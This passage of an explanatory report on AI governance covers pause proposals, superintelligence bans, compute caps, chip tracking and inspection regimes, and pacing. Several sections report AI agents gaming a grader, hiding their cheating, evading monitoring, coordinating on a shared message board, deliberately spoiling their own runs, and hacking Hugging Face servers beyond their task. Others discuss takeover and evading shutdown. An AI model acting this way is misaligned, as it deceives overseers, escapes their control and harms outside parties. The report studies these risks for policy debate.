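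This reply is right about biological weapons but weaker on coups, because a coup takes time and opponents with comparable AI can resist it. Having more holders of advanced AI makes a pandemic more likely, though it can make a coup harder. One policy could address both dangers, because several well-matched institutions can check a government without everyone having a model that can design a virus. Perhaps five or ten independent organisations could hold such models, and courts and legislators could use them too.

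Accountability also has to work in practice. Anthropic had a written contract, expensive lawyers and a public hearing, but it still waited almost six months for a final judgment from one court, and another court ruled against it a month later. In a crisis, someone with sole command of a much stronger AI might need less time than that to seize power. Supporters of a lockdown should therefore want the outside auditors and the second set of keys in place before the models are strong enough for a coup.

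## Development pause: the case for nobody building it yet

Supporters of a development pause want nobody to build a powerful AI yet because they doubt that anyone would be in command of it. Outside auditors and divided keys don't address that doubt, because they are meant to control the people in command.

### Five demands and who gets the veto

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Elon Musk. No laboratory stopped, and Musk started his own AI company that year. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta later pledged to pause or stop if their technology advanced beyond their safeguards,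 according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Each company decides for itself whether its technology has reached that point.

The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, is shorter and more demanding. It now has more than 100,000 signers and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. It leaves open who would decide whether either condition had been met. Companies could still build anything short of superintelligence under the ban.

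Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI refused to sign the 2023 letter because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call on governments to ban advanced AI worldwide, along with the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom notes that the treaty they propose would have no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with help from genetically engineered geniuses.

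In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would give much of the power to a new federal department. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders. The main law of this kind requires private plaintiffs to show that they have already lost money or property, which is difficult when the harm they fear is a future catastrophe.

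| Demand | What would stop | Who could let it resume |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training of models stronger than GPT-4 | The companies, after six months |
| 2025 statement | Superintelligence | Scientists and the public |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Advanced AI, its infrastructure and research into better algorithms, worldwide | Governments in the treaty |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence, models with "precursor" traits and, for a time, other advanced AI | Congress for the bans, the new department for the pause |
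| November lawsuit | The most advanced models of five companies | The courts |

### What the Act would ban

The Act would permanently ban any system that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Three weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had described systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. The change of wording matters because today's best models arguably do match people across such a range.

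The Act would also pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations. A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of top speed would reach that limit in about a month, so the pause would cover much more than the leading companies' largest projects. It would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could therefore shorten the pause by hiring quickly and approving weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. After the pause, companies would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

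The bill's most far-reaching part would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. These include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to get round restrictions and hack into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions.

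Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the Act's sponsors said in September that current models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. By their own description, the Act would outlaw models that companies already sell. The ban on possession could also apply to people who have downloaded a capable open-weight model. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations.

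Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake" that would give up medical and economic progress. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, even for some years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. Sanders and Casar would have the United States seek international agreements but start its domestic pause without waiting for them.

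In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, which he thought some Republicans might support. The evaluator METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. A narrower ban would not affect most uses of AI, but its drafters would have to decide how much of the research an AI may do. The September bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it.

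### Why it might not matter who builds it

The core argument for stopping has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can reliably give a superintelligent system the aims they intend.
2. If it had other aims, people could not stop it.
3. So it does not matter who builds it first.

Supporters of a pause think nobody could control superintelligence, so they reject the question the other positions try to answer, which is who should control it. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, writes that the "inevitable winner" of the race would be AI itself. If he is right, an American victory would be no better than a Chinese one. Guarding the weights would not help either, because the guarded model would itself be the danger. Zuckerberg's personal agents would soon stop obeying their users.

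Aguirre would instead build controllable tools that don't combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence in one system. Such a tool might be superb at designing drugs but unable to run a company. He also argues that many of the dangers, including concentrated power and war, would remain even if somebody worked out how to align AI with human aims.

### Can developers choose what an AI wants?

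Developers train an AI by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than by writing its aims into it. This training strengthens whatever produces those outputs. A model whose aim is to help people and a model whose only aim is a high score may behave identically as long as the grader notices every trick, but they behave differently when cheating would raise the score.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for really helping, and that they are learning to game the grading. He is hard to dismiss as an outsider because he helped to invent the methods that companies now rely on.

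The July break-in at Hugging Face is an example of what he means. OpenAI's agents were looking for answers to their assignment, tried to hide their cheating and told each other that they were breaking their supervisors' rules, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). This is good evidence that training does not reliably produce the aims developers intend. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence's aims, since the agents were trying to get a test result and most models do most of their work as asked.

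People who think advanced AI can be built carefully expect safety methods to improve along with the models. Bostrom suggests that safety research will progress fastest once a highly capable system exists, because researchers can then study it directly, test it under controlled conditions, raise its abilities slowly and use it to help with the safety work.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that researchers get only one chance to control a system strong enough to take over. Researchers can study a system that is too weak to escape and correct it when it misbehaves, but the methods that work on it may fail on the stronger system, which they could not correct afterward. Engineers often lose the first few rockets of a new design, but these researchers would have to succeed on the first attempt.

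This is a serious argument for caution, but it does not establish that the first attempt must fail. Researchers don't yet know how much a weaker system can teach them about a stronger one, and they may learn more if abilities grow gradually than if they leap. The first premise is true of present methods, but researchers can only predict whether it will still be true of the methods available in five years. A pause is partly meant to give them that time.

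### Could people stop it?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who favour resilience over restriction, think such warnings confuse intelligence with power. They argue that a clever system can do little harm without bank accounts, machines or permission to act. In their view, people can use ordinary engineering to keep control of a system even if its aims are bad, by giving it only the access its task requires, monitoring it and building in automatic cut-offs.

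The break-in shows how such limits can fail. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had escaped them. Companies also have commercial reasons to grant agents more access, because an agent that can send payments and change software is more useful than one that must ask permission.

However, the agents depended on computers that OpenAI could switch off. To survive a shutdown attempt, a system would have to copy itself to other machines it had paid for or stolen, and avoid notice until shutting it down became too difficult or disruptive. GPT-6.2 Astra's success against a well-protected test network suggests that hacking would not be the main obstacle. Gaining control of factories, power stations and armies would take longer, unless people had already handed these over to AI. So the second premise depends on how widely governments and companies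 have deployed AI by then, as well as how clever it is.

The conclusion is the weakest part of the argument, because it requires near certainty about both premises. If a careful developer had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a reckless one 60%, it would matter a great deal who went first, but at 97% and 99% it would hardly matter. Yudkowsky and Soares believe something close to the second pair of figures. Most people who worry about AI think the odds are lower, including Christiano, who writes of "high risk".

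The case for a pause does not require such certainty, though. Someone who puts the careful developer's risk at 20% should still want to wait if waiting would bring it down to 10%, depending on how much would be lost by waiting.

### What a year's delay costs

About 60 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73%. Suppose superintelligence could prevent all these deaths from the day it arrived. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay would still save more lives on average than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points, for example from 20% to 19%.

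A more exact figure is slightly lower, because some of those who die during the delay would have died anyway if an immediate launch had gone wrong. If *r* is the risk of launching now and *d* is the share of people who die in a year, the reduction needed is

(1 − *r*) × *d*/(1 − *d*).

If the risk is 20%, this comes to 0.59 percentage points, so safety work would have to remove only about 3% of the danger in a year. If the risk is 2%, it comes to 0.72 points, so safety work would have to remove more than a third. Using the same arithmetic, people can therefore support a pause if they think superintelligence is very dangerous and oppose one if they think it is fairly safe.

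Several other assumptions change the figure:

- No technology would save everyone at once. Drugs need trials, and clinics need staff. If AI prevented half of all deaths in its first year, the break-even point would fall to about 0.37 points.
- Most people who die are old. If AI cured diseases but did not reverse ageing, those it saved might gain ten years each, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. Measured in years of life, the break-even point would be about 0.18 points.
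- If tools that a pause allowed could do some of the medical work, the pause would cost fewer lives.
- Safe superintelligence might prevent other disasters. If it would remove a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from some other cause, that would add about 0.1 points to the cost of waiting.

Counting people not yet born makes by far the largest difference. Extinction would prevent all of them from being born, while a delay of one year or ten years would prevent very few, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would justify a long wait.

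### Bostrom's case for a short pause

Bostrom's vulnerable-world hypothesis supports restricting dangerous technology, but he reaches a less cautious conclusion about advanced AI. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. He argues that not building AI, like refusing the surgery, is also dangerous, since 170,000 people die every day.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds and live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that launching kills everyone, then launching gives a longer life expectancy when

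(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. But this compares launching now with never launching. Anyone who can wait for a safer version should not accept odds anywhere near that.

Bostrom's later models therefore let safety improve over time. In these models, launching at once is usually best if the initial risk is low. If the risk is higher, the best delay is typically under ten years. The longest waits come when safety improves slowly but steadily, because rapid progress soon makes waiting unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. If the risk is extreme and nothing reduces it, the best choice is never to launch. Caring less about the distant future lengthens the wait in most cases, and so does valuing the first extra decades of life more than later ones.

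Bostrom often finds it best to build quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, once he accounts for the burst of safety progress he expects after a capable system exists. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Yudkowsky and Soares would consider that the worst time to rely on a pause, because a system capable of taking over would already be running in a laboratory. The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have ended while models were still far weaker than today's.

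The models also overstate the harm of a short delay, counting more than three times as many deaths as would occur over a few years. They give everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, to match an average of 40 years left to live, but about 1 person in 137 actually dies each year because so many people are young. The discrepancy narrows over several decades as people age.

An average also hides a conflict between generations. An 80-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year, and a healthy 20-year-old less than 0.1%. If they thought only of their own survival, the 80-year-old would accept a year's delay only if it cut the risk from AI by as much as 5 points, while the 20-year-old would accept it for a cut of less than 0.1 points. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off, who include the old and the sick, favours an earlier launch.

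In Bostrom's models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, waiting is the best choice in many cases. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, still reads the paper as a case for rushing and calls that position "abhorrent", which is an understandable reaction. In the introduction to an online version, Bostrom writes that the best timing overall also depends on other important factors, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

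### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm. It could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again. Work could move to less scrupulous developers. If governments exempted their own military projects, the most advanced AI would move from companies into secret programmes, with less outside oversight and more risk of a coup.

The danger that matters most for the design of a pause is an "overhang". Suppose governments stop large training runs for three years while available computing power doubles every year. The first run after the pause could be eight times as large as the last one before, and society would have had no experience with the models in between. Yudkowsky and Soares would avoid this by also stopping infrastructure growth and algorithmic progress. Sanders tried to limit infrastructure in March 2026 with a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial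 Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. A broader ban would leave a smaller overhang, but governments would have to monitor more activity and would disrupt more ordinary uses of computers.

A temporary pause could also become permanent. Officials would be blamed for letting a dangerous system through, but nobody could identify the patients a faster schedule would have saved. The 2025 statement is especially vulnerable to this problem because a small group of scientists could keep the pause in place by denying that a consensus existed. Its supporters might answer that, unlike extinction, a long delay can end at any time.

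### What the public wants

Most Americans prefer a slower pace, but how many depends on the question. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between two priorities. Eighty percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. These answers show support for regulation, which is much less restrictive than a ban.

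The Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI in autumn 2025. Sixty-four percent said either that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Five percent favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and few people would object to proof of safety if the question did not mention the possible drawbacks. Still, the wording is close to the demand in the 2025 statement.

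Polls about a pause itself have found narrower majorities. After the 2023 letter, the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults and estimated that 51% of the public would support a pause on some AI research and 25% would oppose it. In October 2026, an AP-NORC poll found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast.

The pollsters did not ask whether the United States should stop if China did not, or how many years people would wait for a cure they needed. Support for a pause might fall if they mentioned either. The results still suggest that the second condition in the 2025 statement, strong public support for building superintelligence, is far from being met.

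## Enforcing a pause: compute limits, chip tracking and inspection

The most detailed plans for a pause limit computing power because inspectors can measure it. They can count chips, and from the number of chips and the hours they run, they can work out the largest model anyone could have trained. A law that only bans superintelligence gives inspectors nothing to check, because nobody can measure how dangerous a model will be before training it.

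The stricter of two leading designs comes from MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty in fifteen articles. The other design, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, sets much higher limits, which he calls gates, and relies more on the chips themselves to enforce them.

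### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations. This limit is about a fifth of what OpenAI used for its open model gpt-oss-120b. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that today's largest runs probably use more than 10^26 operations, over a hundred times the limit. Companies could keep running their existing models, but could use no more than 10^23 operations to retrain them. New runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval, and smaller ones would not.

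Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and house it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, but would have to give two weeks' notice before moving them. The threshold fits the training limits because 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

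Inspectors would also follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Inside a data centre, inspectors would mainly need to distinguish training from running finished models. Training needs much faster connections between chips, so slow cables would hamper it while still allowing finished models to run. Cameras, power readings and reruns of declared jobs would give further evidence. If the inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

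Under the last part of the draft, countries would ban research on better general-purpose training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways of training a model across many small sites. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

### Aguirre's gates

Aguirre would cap training at 10^27 operations and running a model at 10^20 operations per second, roughly the top speed of 100,000 H100 chips. He counts all the computing that went into a model, so the total for a model distilled from a larger one would include the larger model's total.

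The United States would first ask companies to stop any training run that might pass the gate, and would warn other countries that it might resume if they did not do the same. Within about a year, it would require companies to register training runs above 10^25 operations and chipmakers to build controls into their chips. An international agency would later oversee the limits and could lower them as training methods improved.

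Under these controls, a large cluster would need permission from a remote "governor" at regular intervals, and would stop when the permission ran out. Chips could also be made to connect only to chips on an approved list. To prove its location, a chip would sign a message from a station at a known location, using a secret key, and send it back. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second shows that the chip is at most 150 kilometres away.

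The training gate would stop very little at first. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used for frontier models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer would go from 10^26 to 10^27 operations in about 17 months. Aguirre accepts that his caps would still allow AI strong enough to disrupt society. He would manage those systems with licences and strict legal liability, and use the caps to guard against runaway superintelligence.

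### What inspectors can and cannot see

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three jobs: keeping known chips within the rules, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because smaller clusters are harder to find. The table combines their findings with MIRI's estimates of how fast each cluster could break the draft's limit.

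| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 operations | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | A huge site with its own power lines |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Cooling towers on an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 4 months | Almost nothing; it fits in a 12-metre container |

Satellites therefore work well only for the first two rows. In one test, software that searched satellite images for data centres found all those drawing more than 10 megawatts, about the power 10,000 H100s need, and missed every smaller one. This is a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better, but a cluster of about 1,000 H100s could exceed the draft's limit in under two weeks.

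Electricity records have a similar weakness. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out to a power company, though it could also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a factory. A load of 0.1 megawatts looks like that of millions of ordinary businesses. Foreign inspectors would need the power company's help in either case.

Sales records can show who bought chips without showing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A register based on owners' declarations would miss most of those.

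Site visits give much better evidence, since a data centre is unmistakable from the inside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as usable today, but notes that they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors also have to know which sites to visit.

Mechanisms on the chips could monitor them continuously, but most existing chips lack these, and an owner can refuse a software update that adds them. Aguirre thinks today's chips have the features needed for a first version. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that controls able to withstand a competent government would take two to five years to develop. Both could be right, because a company that wants to keep buying chips is much easier to control than an army that already has them.

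Whistleblowers can report what a project is for, which cameras and satellites cannot show. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. Whistleblowing would work best against large projects, because they have more employees who might report them.

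### How fast a fixed limit weakens

As training methods improve, developers need less computing to reach the same ability. If methods become *r* times as efficient each year, a run capped at 10^24 operations will match an earlier run of *C* operations after

log(*C*/10^24) / log *r* years.

With *r* = 3, the capped run matches an earlier 10^25 run after about 2.1 years. The threefold figure comes from a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the study's finding that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

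Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of ability and finds faster progress than earlier work did, though the results are broadly consistent. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the yearly gain at several-fold, possibly tenfold or more. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls after a model first reaches it.

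| Efficiency gain per year | 10^24 run matches an earlier 10^25 run | 10^24 run matches an earlier 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

An efficiency gain of six to ten times a year seems the safest basis for planning. At that rate, in little more than a year, developers could do within a fixed compute limit what had previously taken ten times as much compute. The 60-fold rate may partly reflect distillation, and it describes catching up with existing models rather than passing them. Catching up still matters for a pause, because it would let a small, unmonitored cluster produce what only a giant data centre can produce now.

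A compute cap might also slow the improvement of methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that a decade of better methods made very small models, trained with about 10^15 operations, only about eight times as efficient, but made frontier models thousands of times as efficient. This is only weak evidence that a cap would slow progress, since a cap of 10^24 operations would allow training runs a billion times larger than those of the small models. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), progress might stall if computing power stopped growing, or researchers might develop methods suited to small runs.

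The alternatives are to keep lowering the limit or to slow the research. As the limit falls, inspectors must look for smaller clusters, and they cannot find the ones lowest in the first table. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that the whole approach would collapse if one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. That risk is MIRI's main reason for restricting research, although Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

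Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress fell in proportion, a tenth of the effort would stretch the 2.1 years in the first row to 21. That estimate is probably too high, because much of the lost effort would have been duplicated work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a model in which four times the research compute only doubles the pace. If effort works the same way, a tenth of the effort would still produce almost a third of the progress, and the limit would lose its factor of ten in under seven years.

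Research is also the hardest activity to police. Scher cites a finding that about half the new methods used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments needing fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers trying to prove a method would eventually need enough chips to attract attention.

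### Models that already exist

MIRI's draft focuses on preventing the training of stronger models, not on controlling what finished ones do. According to its commentary, the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable of speeding progress toward superintelligence just by running. But by late 2026, AI agents were doing part of the research at leading companies. Scher expects them to do a substantial share, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect.

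Inspectors would then have to check what finished models were working on, as well as whether anyone was training new ones. They could restrict chips to approved models or screen the models' work for banned research. But screening everyone's requests would seriously invade people's privacy, and it would miss copied models running on private machines. The draft leaves up to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory unmonitored, which is slightly too little for Kimi K3, at about 1,400 gigabytes when compressed, but enough for many smaller open models.

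Aguirre's speed limit applies to finished models, but it is high enough to allow a million agents at ten agents per chip, a hundred times as many as OpenAI used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. A government that wanted to stop AI-led research would need a much lower limit. MIRI's researchers themselves warn that this objection gets stronger with every month an agreement is delayed.

### Breakouts, and the jump at the end

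Most of the world's AI chips would still exist during a pause. By MIRI's figures, a country with 100,000 H100s could expel the inspectors and complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 12 days. The draft requires a year's notice of withdrawal and makes the departing country give up or disable its large clusters, but a government determined to cheat would ignore both rules. Destroying the chips and the factories might extend the warning time to a decade or more, but people would lose the benefits of the AI they already use.

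A planned end to the pause could cause a similar jump. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, computing capacity doubles every six months, so after three years there would be 64 times as much, enough to make research eight times as fast on the day the limits ended. For this reason, MIRI's draft lets its council cap chip production while allowing replacements and modest growth. Governments could also raise the training limit in steps and test the models at each step. Either measure would make the jump smaller if countries kept to it when they were most eager to resume.

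### States that never join

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would delay frontier AI development by only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China paused too, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. The draft agreement would therefore deny chips and chipmaking machines to countries that don't join, which should work while so few firms can make them. Taiwan, whose diplomatic status makes signing difficult, could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

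If a country goes ahead anyway, the draft allows sanctions, then cyberattacks and seizures, and air strikes as a last resort. These are much the same threats as in MAIM, and they carry the same risk of war if the target has nuclear weapons.

### What arms control has achieved

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear states down. It did not stop India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, or North Korea, which left, from building nuclear weapons. MIRI's researchers accept this record and conclude that an agreement on superintelligence must not allow even one such failure.

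Nuclear inspectors have done best at sites they knew about. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities, using about 1,400 cameras. But Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while the agency was inspecting its declared sites, and inspectors uncovered the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency later gained wider rights to look for undeclared material. Negotiators have also left activities out of treaties when they could not verify compliance. For example, the 1963 test ban allowed underground nuclear explosions because they were hard to detect.

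The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned the programme's size from a scientist who defected in 1989. His defection supports the case for protecting whistleblowers, but it came 14 years after the ban took effect.

Large data centres, like nuclear plants, are expensive, conspicuous and dependent on rare equipment. AI research is more like biology, because a small team can do it in an ordinary building and much of the legal work looks the same as the banned work. An agreement could probably keep countries from openly training much larger models for some years. Its research ban would be far less certain to work, and going by the efficiency figures above, the training limit would not last long without an effective research ban.

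### Who inspects the inspectors?

Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify who would run the system. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China would run it. At first, they would be the only members of the Executive Council, which would appoint the director of the technical staff, and either country could veto the staff's decisions. Other countries could suggest amendments but not vote on them. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present in its data centre.

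The same rules would let China and the United States each block surprise inspections on their own soil, because a visit to a suspected site needs the agreement of the whole council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, such a visit goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, and the accused state has no vote. No country has ever requested a surprise visit under that treaty. MIRI's draft also gives foreign inspectors less access to sensitive facilities, such as military data centres, where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project. The two powers would therefore have to rely on their spies to check each other.

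Governments would also gain power over their own citizens. They could question researchers, track where they worked, and punish them for teaching or publishing banned methods. The director could widen the definition of restricted research immediately, and the change could stand for up to 30 days without the council's agreement. Since 1946, the United States has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone writes it down, and its Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that violates freedom of speech.

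Aguirre's scheme needs fewer inspectors, but it would let the governor, who grants chips permission to run, shut them down by withholding it. Unless the law said otherwise, the governor would be the company that sold the chips. Nvidia, whose chips provide about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, could then shut down most of that capacity. Aguirre suggests requiring signatures from several governors. Stopping a data centre would take three refusals if any three of five governors could grant permission, but only one if all five had to sign.

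Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because a private company could build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This is a good answer for anyone who expects that to happen soon, but a weaker one for someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away, since the surveillance would begin at once. It also doesn't justify letting the two strongest countries judge themselves. Taking away an accused country's vote on inspections would correct the worst of that, but the United States and China would both have to agree, and the draft gives them the veto partly to persuade them to sign.

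## Pacing: slowing down without stopping, and who would set the speed

A treaty like MIRI's would take years to negotiate even if governments wanted one. In 2026, people inside the AI companies began to ask for a smaller change, which they call pacing. Companies would keep training stronger models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up, whereas a pause would stop that training until a stated condition is met. The argument over pacing is about how fast companies may go and who decides.

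### What the July statement asked for

"Pacing the Frontier", a signed statement published on July 28, 2026, asks only that the US government support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list from that evening, with 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter of them anonymous. The total had reached 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026). The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left to start a rival.

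The signatories wanted the tools for a slowdown to exist in case one ever became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not propose a speed, a trigger or who would decide, which helps explain why people from competing companies could all sign. OpenAI also endorsed the idea, but spoke of a need to pace "at some point in the future".

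Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as TheZvi, thinks even this much was worth having. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he argues that governments and companies cannot improvise cooperation in an emergency, so without preparation they would either fail to slow down or do it by much worse means.

### Faster research

The signers were worried about AI that does AI research. By November, such AI had nearly doubled the pace of improvement at Anthropic, according to METR findings reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). On November 20 METR also reported that models' "time horizons" were doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which are mostly about software. A model's time horizon is how many hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best public models had reached about 27 hours, up from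 about one hour in March 2025.

If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year. At that rate, models would go from tasks that take about three working days to tasks that take nearly seven working weeks. A safety study that took a year would describe models that companies had long since replaced.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July

The other reason for pacing was the attack on Hugging Face. On July 8 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and collect a "flag", a piece of text that proved its success. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. By mistake, it gave some of them impossible exercises.

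Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents in a software store they all used. One agent set up a message board, and by July 13 about 1,200 agents had joined it and sent over 70,000 messages and files.

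Within hours the agents could produce the flag for any exercise. But they wrongly believed that the scoring software would read the record of their work and reject a flag they had not earned, so they looked for a way to fool it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others deliberately spoiled their own chances of passing so they could run experiments for the group, sometimes after "recruiters" had pressed them to.

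Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. On July 10 one of them found working Hugging Face passwords or keys exposed on the internet. Early the next day it uploaded a malicious dataset that made the company's server give out unrelated data, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own code on the servers. About 700 agents joined the attack because they thought it would help the others, though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. The attack faded on July 12, when many runs had ended and the search had turned up little about the scorer.

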